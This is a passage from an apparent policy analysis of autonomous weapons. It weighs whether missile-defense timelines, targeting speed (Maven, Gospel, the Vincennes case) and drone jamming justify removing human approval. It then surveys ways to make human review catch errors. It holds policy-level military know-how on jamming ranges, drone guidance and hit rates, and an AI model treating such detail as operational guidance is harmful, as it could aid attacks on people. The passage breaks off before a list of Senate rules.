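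Under the earlier model of review, an operator who blocks ten good shots for each mistaken one would do far more harm than good here. If the system mistakes a flock of birds for a missile, the ship may waste an interceptor, which CBS News reports can cost as much as $4 million. If a hesitant operator rejects a real missile, dozens of sailors may die.

The risk is lower but not zero. In 2003, a Patriot system shot down a British Tornado jet. Falling bullets and fragments can also hurt people. SIPRI notes that the land-based version of Phalanx can engage only incoming projectiles, while the ship-based version can also fire at small boats, apparently because the danger to bystanders is greater on land. The US military had similar concerns about systems that protect tanks by firing explosives at incoming rockets, since soldiers or civilians may be standing beside the tank.

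### What the Vincennes crew did with its time

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had more time than any crew in the missile table, but still shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on July 3, 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the aircraft. Meanwhile, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had tilted the ship sharply.

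*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, describes a chain of small errors. The ship picked up a military identification signal, probably from a fighter on the ground, and an operator matched it to the airliner. A sailor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight, partly because it was 27 minutes late and the airports were in different time zones. The ship's computer then gave the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to an American jet far away. When the captain asked about the old number, he was told that the aircraft was descending. That was true of the American jet, but the airliner was climbing. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, writing in 1988, could not explain the report of a descent. It came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, and he doubted that it was decisive.

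The investigating admiral thought stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Events aboard a nearby frigate, USS Sides, support this explanation. Its captain, David Carlson, was tracking the same aircraft and had also been told it was a fighter. But it was climbing steadily, gave off no fighter radar signals and did not react when the Sides aimed its missile radar at it, so Carlson concluded it was an airliner. He assumed the more advanced Vincennes had a better picture and did not share his conclusion.

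The case therefore shows that people can misuse even several minutes, but it is weak evidence for full autonomy. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft approaching the ship would have killed the same passengers. A narrower rule, to fire only at objects that behaved like cruise missiles, would have spared them, because the airliner was thousands of feet up and climbing. The chairman proposed a simpler remedy, a large display showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

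Some of the time pressure was also avoidable. Cox writes that after the gunboats fired near the ship's helicopter, the captain turned back toward them at maximum speed and entered Iranian waters against standing orders. The Pentagon's report instead put the main blame on Iran for starting the fight and letting an airliner fly into it. Either way, once the Vincennes was under the flight path, its crew had minutes to make a decision they might not have faced farther away.

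### Speed that commanders choose

Most attacks on launchers, depots and headquarters have no deadline of this kind, yet armies now find such targets much faster than they used to. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that Gospel, a system that recommends targets such as buildings, had produced 100 targets a day during the May 2021 war in Gaza. He said the army had previously produced about 50 a year there, and that it attacked about half of Gospel's targets. If Gospel kept up that pace for all 11 days of the war, it produced as many targets as the army previously had in 22 years.

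In the United States, the 18th Airborne Corps built a targeting cell around Maven. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that this cell, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell that used more than 2,000. The comparison comes from exercises and concerns efficiency, so it does not show whether the smaller cell made fewer mistakes. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency ran Maven, told a 2025 conference that one cell had used it in an exercise to cut the time between detecting and engaging a target from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025).

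Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour to attack or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. With 2,000 people, it would get two hours. If software let 20 people do the work of 2,000, the army could assign 200 of the other 1,980 to check targets and still save most of the labor. How much checking each target gets therefore depends on how many people the army chooses to assign.

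Marijan writes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that Maven's first large test came in Iran, where American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Hvylya reports that officials say Maven can handle 5,000 a day, so the actual rate was about 7 percent of that. If Maven can handle that many, something other than the software, such as the supply of missiles or of worthwhile targets, limited the pace of strikes, and the staff may have had more time to check targets than the software's speed suggests.

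Officially, people approved all of these strikes, so even 1,000 attacks in a day did not require autonomous weapons. The quality of that approval is less certain. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

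### More attacks can outweigh fewer errors

Supporters of faster targeting often point out that AI can also make each attack more accurate. But the total harm from wrong strikes depends on three things:

total harm = number of attacks × wrong-strike rate × harm per wrong strike

Suppose new software halves the wrong-strike rate, and the army uses it to carry out three times as many attacks. The numbers are invented.

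| | Attacks | Wrong-strike rate | Deaths per wrong strike | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 2% | 3 | 60 |
| After | 3,000 | 1% | 3 | 90 |

If an army triples its attacks and halves the chance that each one hits the wrong target, deaths from mistaken attacks rise by half, because 3 × ½ = 1.5. To keep those deaths from rising, it must cut the error rate to a third of its original level. Kraus notes that more efficient targeting could lead decision-makers to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk.

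The formula leaves out civilians killed in attacks on lawful targets, and their number also tends to grow with the number of attacks. The wrong-strike rate may also rise above 1 percent, because staffs usually attack the targets they are surest of first, and the evidence for the extra 2,000 may be weaker.

Faster targeting also means that an army carries out more strikes before it learns of a mistake. Marijan warns that mistakes can spread faster when targeting decisions are made faster. Suppose a database wrongly labels a type of building, and the army needs three days after the first wrong strike to discover this. At 100 strikes a day, it will carry out 300 more before it can correct the error, but at 1,000 a day it will carry out 3,000. This problem applies equally to autonomous weapons and AI-assisted humans, and removing human approval to attack even faster would make it worse.

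### Could faster attacks shorten a war?

A commander could reply that the army has to destroy a certain number of targets to win, and that destroying them sooner ends the war sooner. American officials made part of this argument about Iran. Klare reports that they credited Maven's speed with letting the United States disable Iranian forces faster than Iran could rebuild them.

If tripling the number of attacks per day cut the war to a third of its length, the total number of attacks would stay the same, and halving the error rate would halve the deaths from wrong strikes. Even a smaller reduction in the war's length would lower these deaths, as long as the war became more than a third shorter. A shorter war would also prevent deaths from enemy fire, hunger or disease, so a faster campaign could save lives overall even if it caused more wrong strikes.

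It is much less clear whether faster targeting shortens wars. The enemy may disperse, hide or keep fighting after losing most of the targets on the list, and a staff that runs out of good targets may start attacking worse ones. The war in Gaza that began in October 2023 lasted two years, although Israel had Gospel from the start. That doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows how long the war would have lasted with slower targeting. But a commander who argues that faster targeting will shorten a war should be able to say which enemy capability the extra strikes will destroy and why losing it would end the fighting sooner.

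A good reason to attack quickly does not by itself justify full autonomy, because people may still have time to approve every target. Suppose an army wants to attack 500 separate fixed targets at once. If each approval takes 72 seconds, 20 reviewers can check them all in half an hour before launch. Removing the reviewers would save that half hour, but this would seldom change how long a war lasts.

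### Does an opponent's autonomy force one's own?

General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it was passing targets to Ukraine, told Manson that adversaries will "choose for you" whether to automate. The argument is that an army whose weapons wait for a person will lose to one whose weapons no longer do.

The argument that the speed of combat requires full autonomy is strongest in defense. Faster missiles or larger swarms leave defenders less time to respond, and the calculations above show that this can make it impossible for a person to approve each target.

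The argument from speed also applies to some attacks, mainly duels in which the first side to fire survives. Suppose two armed ground robots meet, and the enemy robot fires three seconds after detecting its opponent. An autonomous robot could fire after two seconds, but one that needs human approval takes eight and loses. Fighter aircraft at close range, or a radar and the drone hunting it, may be in a similar position. But better perception can sometimes substitute for autonomy. If the robots approach each other at a combined 50 kilometers per hour and one can see 500 meters farther, its operator gains 36 seconds. That advantage disappears if the enemy gets equally good sensors, or if walls and trees keep both sides from seeing far.

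Duels of this kind usually involve military machines, but whether full autonomy is acceptable also depends on where they happen. A robot that fires within two seconds at anything resembling another armed robot may be acceptable in an empty trench, but on a street where people are fleeing in cars, no one would have time to notice them before it fired.

The argument is much weaker for attacks on buildings, supply trucks or suspected fighters in a town, because an enemy's autonomous drones do not make these targets move faster. The drones may force an artillery crew to drive away within two minutes of firing, because the shot reveals its position. But the crew can stay hidden while the staff checks the target, then fire and leave, so the staff has about as much time to decide as before.

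An enemy's greater numbers can push an army toward autonomy even when reaction times do not. If each of the army's drones needs a pilot, an enemy whose drones fly themselves can put far more of them in the air. The army can respond by automating flight, navigation and the search for targets while people still approve the attacks, or by investing in automatic defenses against the enemy's drones. It could also copy an enemy that lets drones choose their own targets, but this helps only if human approval is what limits the army's attacks.

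One side's decision to automate can also pressure the other to do the same. Two armies might both prefer that people approve attacks in towns, yet each may give up human approval for fear that the other already has. An agreement could help them avoid this, but Kraus notes that after more than a decade of efforts at the United Nations, governments had not even agreed on a definition of autonomy. Even without an agreement, an army can automate its defenses against munitions and keep human approval for attacks in towns, since automating the defenses does not require automating the attacks.

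## Does jamming require full autonomy?

People can't approve or cancel an attack without a working link to the weapon, even if they have plenty of time to decide. Jamming can break that link, and both armies in Ukraine jam each other's drones constantly. An army can respond by making the link harder to break or by automating some of the operator's work on the weapon itself.

### How jamming breaks the link

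A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. It depends on two radio signals, one carrying video to the pilot and one carrying commands back. A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal.

The last part of the flight is often the most exposed to jamming, because a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometers from a jammer beside the target, and both transmit at the same power. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals equally strongly. When it is 250 meters from the jammer, the jamming signal is about 1,500 times as strong as the pilot's commands. The video signal the pilot receives is also weakest near the target, because the drone is farthest away.

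CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and companies, reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 meters. A drone flying at 90 kilometers per hour crosses that distance in 8 to 12 seconds. Larger jammers can disrupt drones over much wider areas, and Ukraine's own jamming often interferes with its drones too.

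The link can also fail without jamming. A drone 20 kilometers from an antenna 4 meters high loses contact when it drops below about 8 meters, even over flat ground, according to the horizon formula used earlier for ships. Hills and buildings can block the signal sooner.

### Keeping the operator connected

The table lists the main technical answers to jamming, starting with the one that takes least from the operator.

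| Answer to jamming | Who selects the individual target | Who can still call off the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber-optic cable | Operator | Operator, unless the cable breaks |
| Relays and jam-resistant radio | Operator | Operator, while the link holds |
| Terminal guidance | Operator, before the drone locks on | Operator, only if the link survives |
| Search for a set type of target in a set area | Software | Nobody, once the link is gone |
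| Open search, with few limits on type or area | Software | Nobody, once the link is gone |

A fiber-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fiber as it flies. The fiber carries the video and commands, so radio jamming can't interrupt them, and the operator can watch the target until impact. Serhii Melnyk, a Ukrainian analyst, said in January 2026 that such drones made up at most 15 percent of drones along the front (Ukrainska Pravda, *Drone shortages and severed links*, 2026).

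Estimates for Russia vary widely. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces put the fiber-optic share of Russian FPV drones at 15 to 20 percent, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*. But a Ukrainian drone operator quoted in Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026) said in May that fiber-optic drones made up 90 percent of those Russia used for attacks in one combat area. Both figures could be right, since the first covers Russian forces in general.

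The reported supply figures are hard to reconcile with soldiers' accounts. Ukraine's former defense minister said the armed forces received 352,000 fiber-optic drones between July 2025 and January 2026, or nearly 60,000 a month. The manufacturer of a Russian model claims Russia makes up to 50,000 a month. Yet Ukrainian soldiers told Ukrainska Pravda that the Russians were better supplied, and some complained of defective drones. Neither figure shows how many working drones reach the front.

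Cables also limit a drone's range. Most Ukrainian units use them at 15 to 25 kilometers, although some now reach 50. The spool adds more than a kilogram to the drone's weight. Still, according to the Atlantic Council, Russian fiber-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position in the Kursk region unsustainable before Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025. An army can therefore gain a major advantage under heavy jamming while operators control every attack.

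Relay drones can carry a radio signal around hills, and radios that keep changing frequency are harder to jam. In 2024 the American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers running at once. The drone then flew 95 kilometers into contested territory, found an air-defense battery and sent back its coordinates for a rocket strike. CSIS attributes this account to the company and adds that relays are not always available or reliable.

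A drone can also fly through a jammed area by itself and leave the attack to the pilot. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a cruise-control mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until the connection returns. Ukraine's long-range drones cross a 60-kilometer-wide belt of jamming along the Russian border, and some find their way by comparing live images with stored ones. One long-range model, the Lyutyi, flies parts of its route by itself, but an operator mostly steers the final approach, even to a target more than 1,250 kilometers away. Officials wouldn't explain how the operator stays in contact. The operator often has no video, so manual control doesn't guarantee that anyone can see who is near the target.

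### What terminal guidance does to hit rates

With terminal guidance, the pilot finds a target on the video and flips a switch. Software marks the object, follows it from frame to frame and steers the drone into it. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link works, but the attack continues without the pilot if jamming cuts the link.

Better machine perception lets the pilot choose the target from farther away, before the drone reaches the jammer. CSIS reports that the distance at which the software recognizes targets has grown from 300 meters to an average of one kilometer in combat. That is well outside the range of a portable jammer, so people can use the improvement and still choose the target themselves.

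The most cited hit rates come from the same report, in which interviewees from several Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Companies that sell the guidance benefit from reporting a large improvement, but the soldiers interviewed gave the same figures.

Other estimates for piloted drones are somewhat higher. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months on a Ukrainian drone team in 2024 and 2025. Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower* puts Jajcay's overall success rate at 20 to 30 percent and lists part failures, weather and lost signals among the causes of failure. A Ukrainian official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor said in 2024 that most units hit 30 to 50 percent of their targets, while new pilots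 could hit as few as 10 percent. The official predicted a hit rate of about 80 percent with AI.

The gain therefore depends on the pilot. Going from 15 to 75 percent is a fivefold improvement, but a skilled pilot who already hits 40 percent of targets would not quite double that rate. Video can also reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes moving targets hard to hit. The onboard software avoids that delay, so some of the gain is unrelated to jamming.

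Terminal guidance may also reduce accidental harm, because fewer drones fail. At a success rate of 15 percent, hitting 100 trucks takes about 667 drones, and 567 of them fail. At 75 percent, it takes about 133, and 33 fail. Many failed drones fall in empty fields, but some land in populated areas with live explosives.

Pilots disagree about how well the software works. One told Reuters that a 20-kilometer strike on what appeared to be a tank would have been impossible without it, according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025). Another, quoted by Euromaidan Press, called the software "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground.

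Its use has grown quickly since then. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025 and on larger, fixed-wing drones to 2026. In September 2026, a defense source told Rozouvan that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 American-made Hornet drones in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting (*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The source did not say how many hit their targets. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) reports that analysts identified 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian logistics vehicles in May. That count can't be used to calculate a hit rate because it covers a different period and leaves out drones that missed.

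### When the software selects the target

It can also be unclear whether the Hornet's AI guidance is completing an attack or choosing a target. Analysts quoted in *Ukraine’s New Drones Give It Strike Capabilities That HIMARS Couldn’t* (2026) say that engineers can train the AI to recognize Russian logistics trucks and attack one even after losing contact with the operator. If the operator had already chosen the truck, the software is only finishing the attack, but if it finds the truck after the link fails, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The figure of more than 10,000 Hornets doesn't distinguish between these cases.

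The Russian drone described earlier, which killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, had no antenna, so nobody could have called it off. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, an operator sends this kind of drone to a place such as a gas station, where it picks out a target such as a propane tank by itself. The Insider adds that the Zaporizhzhia drone failed to get around a building near the station. A pilot with live video might have avoided the building or aborted the attack, but jamming might also have cut the pilot's connection.

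The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage. They showed reporters two other drones of the same kind, each containing an Nvidia minicomputer. They say Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine was testing systems that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths.

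An army might want weapons that search for targets by themselves if it lacks the communication links to control attacks on moving targets far behind the front. The Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), an investigation with the Ukrainian news site AIN, argues that humans can control such attacks only through satellite internet such as Starlink or a complex network of relays. Without either, an army can only strike places whose coordinates it already knows. The institute thinks this is why Russia is working toward autonomous search.

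It also argues that launching enough cheap weapons would make up for algorithms that were wrong 25 percent of the time. That is true only of the military result. If 1,000 drones each attack something and 250 attack the wrong thing, the army still hits 750 targets, but the other 250 drones may hit civilian trucks with people inside.

In an open search, the software would largely decide even the type of target or the area. The 2024 test with ten drones near Bakhmut, mentioned earlier, reportedly came close because it set few limits on the type of target. The account of the test comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, and Ukraine has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). In this account, the drones cut their own communications link, so jamming did not force them to act alone. The article also warns that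 such attacks may leave no video or operator logs for investigators.

### What can change after a person has chosen

Suppose a pilot locks a drone onto a military truck and then loses the link. Before the drone hits, a family on bicycles may come around the corner, or the driver may climb out with raised hands. The law of war forbids attacking someone who has surrendered. One prisoner quoted by CSIS said Russian soldiers had surrendered after seeing only Ukrainian drones.

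The software can also make a mistake after the pilot has chosen the right target. If the truck drives behind a bus, the tracker may follow the bus when the two separate. The pilot would notice only if the video still worked and showed the marker jumping to the wrong vehicle.

Software on the drone could catch some of these problems without a radio link. It could turn away from unexpected people, as suggested earlier, and break off the attack when the tracked object changes shape or disappears behind something else. Surrender is harder to recognize. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller quote the International Committee of the Red Cross as saying that protecting people who are out of the fight requires "highly contextual" judgments by humans. Trabucco and Heller reply that whether machines will ever do this better than soldiers is an empirical question.

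A working link gives a careful operator the chance to stop an attack, but it does not protect civilians from an operator who wants to attack them. The Institute for the Study of War notes that FPV pilots can see exactly what they are about to hit, yet Russian pilots have struck obvious civilians so often that people call the practice a "human safari". A UN inquiry concluded that these tactics amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

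### Ten seconds and one hour without a link

The longer a weapon flies after a person last looks, the more can change. In one attack, the pilot locks onto a truck 250 meters away, the link fails immediately, and the drone hits the truck ten seconds later. In another, an operator tells a drone to search a district for military trucks. The link fails soon after launch, and the drone finds a truck an hour later.

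The table uses invented rates for how often someone arrives near the target, averaging once every 30 minutes on a quiet road and once every minute on a busy street. If arrivals are random and average λ per minute, the chance of at least one arrival in t minutes is 1 − e^(−λt).

| | Ten seconds | One hour |
|---|---|---|
| Distance a person can walk | 14 meters | 5 kilometers |
| Distance a car can drive at 50 km/h | 140 meters | 50 kilometers |
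| Chance of an arrival on a quiet road | 0.6% | 86% |
| Chance of an arrival on a busy street | 15% | Almost certain |
| What the operator approved | This truck | Any truck of a certain type |

Almost anyone who could reach the truck in ten seconds is already close by, so the pilot can check for them before locking on if the video shows the surrounding 150 meters. Losing the link also takes away less than ten seconds of useful control, because a pilot whose video arrives three seconds late could not react to anything that happened in the last three seconds anyway. But even a short gap can be too long in a town, given the 15 percent chance on a busy street.

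After an hour, the last picture shows very little about who is near the target. The operator also never saw the truck that the drone attacks, so the approval was not a decision about that truck. Russian Lancet drones fall between these cases. Trabucco and Heller describe them as circling a set area and then attacking a target chosen in advance, normally under human supervision. If such a drone loses its link for half an hour, it has to recognize one particular vehicle again and may confuse it with another of the same model.

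An advocate of autonomy could object that armies already use weapons they can't call back. An artillery shell may fly for a minute, and a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometers per hour takes an hour to reach a target 900 kilometers away. But people usually aim these weapons at a fixed place that they have already examined. If the target is a fuel depot, someone may still walk into it during that hour, but it is still the depot they examined. The person who approves the attack can also allow for the delay, for example by striking at night. A drone that searches for trucks involves the same delay, but it also chooses its target after launch.

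Approval can also become outdated long before launch. The strike at Minab relied on information that was years old, so even a perfect link to the missiles would have helped only if someone had used it to look at the school.

### What jamming does and does not justify

Jamming is a strong reason to let a weapon complete an attack on its own. If a pilot has chosen a military vehicle on an open road and a jammer will cut the link for the last ten seconds, terminal guidance can turn a likely miss into a likely hit. The pilot loses the chance to react to a late change, but such changes are rare over so short a time. Near a clinic or a market, losing the link for ten seconds may be a reason to control the weapon through a cable instead, or not to attack.

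Jamming is a much weaker reason to let the weapon choose its target, because people can usually choose before the link fails or after it returns. They can select a building or a parked launcher from earlier reconnaissance. They can lock onto a vehicle before the drone enters a jammed area, or let the drone cross that area and reconnect on the other side. They may be able to control the drone through a cable if the target is within about 50 kilometers.

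A drone with terminal guidance alone still needs a link until the operator has picked a target, although RSIS describes drones with AI guidance as immune to jamming because they no longer need one. So if an enemy jams a whole region and the army has no cable, relay or satellite link that works there, only a weapon that searches by itself can attack moving vehicles that nobody has located in advance.

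In that situation, jamming gives an army a military reason to use autonomous weapons, but it does not make the software better at telling a military truck from a civilian one. The army has to weigh the value of the targets it would otherwise miss against the wrong strikes it would add, which nobody could observe or stop remotely. Autonomy may be justified against warships on an empty stretch of sea, where there are few civilian objects the drone could mistake for them. It is much less likely to be justified on a highway that civilian trucks also use.

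If an army allows autonomous search only as a backup, its enemy can trigger that search by jamming the link. A weapon that was under human control would then select its own targets, perhaps in a town where the army would never have approved such a search. The army could instead program any drone that loses its link before locking on to keep flying until it reconnects, turn back, or come down in an empty field. According to RSIS, drones in the Hornet's class cost thousands of dollars each. If one in ten of the 10,000 Hornets had abandoned its attack, Ukraine would have lost about 1,000 drones in three months, worth several million dollars, and the chance to hit any trucks they would have found.

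## How could human review be made to catch errors?

Even with enough time and a working link to the weapon, human reviewers protect civilians only if they catch mistakes. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members of Congress in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Oliverio. An army can change what reviewers see, how long they have and which targets reach them. The evidence for most of these changes comes from other fields, or from single errors that reviewers might have caught if the changes had been in place.

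### Recording the human judgment first

An analyst can record a verdict on the image of a suspected launcher before seeing the software's label. The label can't influence that first verdict, but it can still change the final one. In Holbrook's experiment with simulated drone strikes, people usually reversed their initial decisions when a robot disagreed. In the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who gave their own opinion first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's first.

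The analyst's first verdict is more useful if every disagreement with the AI goes to another person, whatever the analyst decides afterward. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the effect. In the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, the physicians first answered correctly in 48, but they kept only 31 of those answers. If every initial disagreement had gone to another physician, that physician would have reviewed at least 48 of the AI's errors. About 171 of the AI's 644 correct answers would also have been sent for review, whereas the physicians ultimately overrode only 67.

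The analyst also has to examine every target from scratch. If that takes ten minutes, reviewing the roughly 340 targets that American forces struck on an average day in Iran would take 57 hours, or about seven analysts working eight-hour shifts. A second opinion on 30 percent of the targets would take two more analysts. Nine or so analysts is a small staff for a campaign of that size, although ten minutes may be too long for a target that is about to move.

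### Referring only some targets

Reviewers could examine the riskiest targets at length instead of checking every target briefly. Spending an hour on each of the riskiest 100 targets would take 100 hours, while spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours.

Choosing the 100 cases is difficult. Agarwal and colleagues found that people help most where an AI is uncertain, but software can be confident about a target because its data are wrong. An army can avoid this problem by choosing cases by their possible consequences or the age of the evidence. For example, it could send reviewers every target near homes or a clinic and every building without a recent image. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used for the Minab school was seven years old, so the second rule would have sent the school to a reviewer.

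A similar rule already existed. The legal researcher Natali Gbele writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that when target information is outdated, intelligence officers should consult the agency that supplies satellite imagery. Yet The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. If they are right, another warning might not have helped. A stronger rule would block the strike until a named person had resolved the warning, though some good targets would be dropped from that day's list.

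### Giving the reviewer separate information

A reviewer who reads the same file as the analyst can check little more than the analyst's reasoning. An army could give the reviewer recent images, public maps and local websites instead, and ask what the building is before revealing what the analyst thinks it is.

Gbele notes that journalists identified the Minab school as civilian from public sources alone. The military also had separate information that it did not use. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. These examples are strong, but they look stronger in hindsight because investigators already knew which source held the answer. A reviewer working before a strike would have to search many sources that contained nothing useful.

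Staff can search for separate information about a building months before a war. Getting it for a truck may require sending another drone, and the truck may leave before the drone arrives.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

Supervisors can add targets they know are wrong to a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security services similarly project images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The tests also make errors less rare, which may help reviewers keep noticing them. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that brief practice sessions with full feedback, in which the items people were searching for appeared often, helped them keep finding those items afterward when they were rare.

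Two test cases a day would add only 4 percent to the work of an analyst who checks 50 targets a day, but measuring one person takes a while. After ten days, an analyst who had caught 14 of 20 errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent. Ten analysts would complete 100 tests in five days, and if they caught 70 errors, the range for the group would narrow to about 60 to 78 percent.

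The tests have to resemble real mistakes. A school on a former military site, with an old label and an old photograph, would be a much better test than a city bus labeled "tank", which would show only whether the reviewer was paying attention. Supervisors should also include confirmed military targets, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. They must also make sure to remove every test case before it reaches a weapon, since a fictional target at a real address could get people killed.

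### Limiting approvals per hour

A limit of six approvals an hour would give a reviewer ten minutes for each target, 30 times as long as the reviews that +972's sources described. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators now have so little time to review targets that mistakes are certain.

A limit gives reviewers time to check a target carefully but can't make them use it. A reviewer could still approve a target after 20 seconds and spend the rest of the ten minutes on something else. An army should therefore combine a limit with test cases, which would show whether reviewers were using the extra time. A limit also doesn't correct wrong information in a target's file.

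The limit does little harm when targets stay where they are. In July, the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Slower approval would mostly have postponed attacks on the buildings on that list, though the enemy could have used the delay to move equipment out. Haste is easier to justify for mobile launchers. A commander could exempt them from the limit, but should have to record each exemption so that exemptions do not become routine.

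### Training people with one system

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes that soldiers should initially treat opaque AI systems somewhat as they would treat dogs. The soldier would be the system's handler instead of its user, and would be clearly responsible for what it does. A dog handler trains with a dog long enough to learn when to rely on it, and someone who worked with one targeting system for months might learn its weaknesses the same way.

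Wood also distinguishes between kinds of trust that people often confuse. A system can reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without checking whether civilians are nearby. Its handler would have to know what it doesn't check, as well as how often it is right. A system that strikes less reliably may deserve more trust if the reason is that safeguards for civilians prevent some of its strikes.

The argument is philosophical, and its best support comes from the experiments in which feedback seemed to help people work with AI. Long familiarity can also lead people to trust a system too much, as it did with the Patriot crews. Unlike a dog, a system can change overnight, because a software update can make it partly unfamiliar even to an experienced handler. Most of the time required is spent before combat, in initial training and in retraining after each major update.

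*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving people further from individual attacks. It argues that controlling each action is micromanagement once robots are highly autonomous, and that commanders should instead set the purpose, the acceptable risk and the limits, as they do for trusted subordinates. This may be the only practical way to direct hundreds of robots, but it gives nobody an additional chance to notice that a target is a school.

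### AI that checks human intelligence

The roles can also be reversed, so that people build the target list and software checks it for mistakes. The software can compare each entry with newer images, public maps and other databases, and flag any conflict for a person to resolve. Larry Lewis told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Software can check every entry on a long list every night, and it doesn't become less thorough when errors are rare.

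Suppose that 26 of 13,000 targets are wrong, and that the software flags 90 percent of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the others. It would flag about 23 real errors and 260 good targets. Checking each flag for half an hour would take staff about 140 hours, compared with 6,500 hours for the whole list. If the targets are buildings, the army usually loses only that half hour to a false alarm, but it loses the target if a reviewer mistakenly vetoes it.

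A software check fails if it relies on the same faulty data as the people. Feldstein warns that a design flaw can have outsized effects because machines now do so much of the work of combining intelligence. If the software flags nothing, staff may also take that as proof that a target is sound, as some apparently did before the Minab strike. The display should show which sources the software compared and how old they were, even when it found no problem.

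Central Command has since adopted much of this arrangement, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026. The command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more public information and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

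These changes directly address the error at Minab, but Maven still can't correct the official databases. If nobody fixes a wrong entry, a unit that takes it straight from the database may never see the warning. People must also act on the flags, the step that failed according to CNN's sources. Some defense officials still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another such strike. The published account does not include the number of wrong entries the new checks have caught.

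### The legal duty to verify

Under the rule of precautions, how much a commander must check depends on the time, information and technical means available. A commander who attacks from a distance may rely on intelligence services, but must still judge whether their information is reliable.

Gbele argues in the Völkerrechtsblog article that when AI helps to produce that information, the duty also covers the AI. A person's final decision would not be enough if that person saw only what an opaque or poorly tested system had selected. On this reading, a reviewer should check how old the underlying data are and seek confirmation from a source outside the system. The reviewer also needs to know how well the software performs in similar conditions, which only the army can establish by testing it.

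This is one scholar's interpretation, but its main point follows from the ordinary rule. If journalists could recognize the school from public sources, the military could feasibly have done so too. By the same reasoning, an army that owns an AI tool for comparing old entries with new images could have a duty to use it, since the tool is one of the technical means available. Lack of time would be a weak excuse for not checking a building that had been in the files for years.

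### What American rules require

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the annual defense bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes what they would require:

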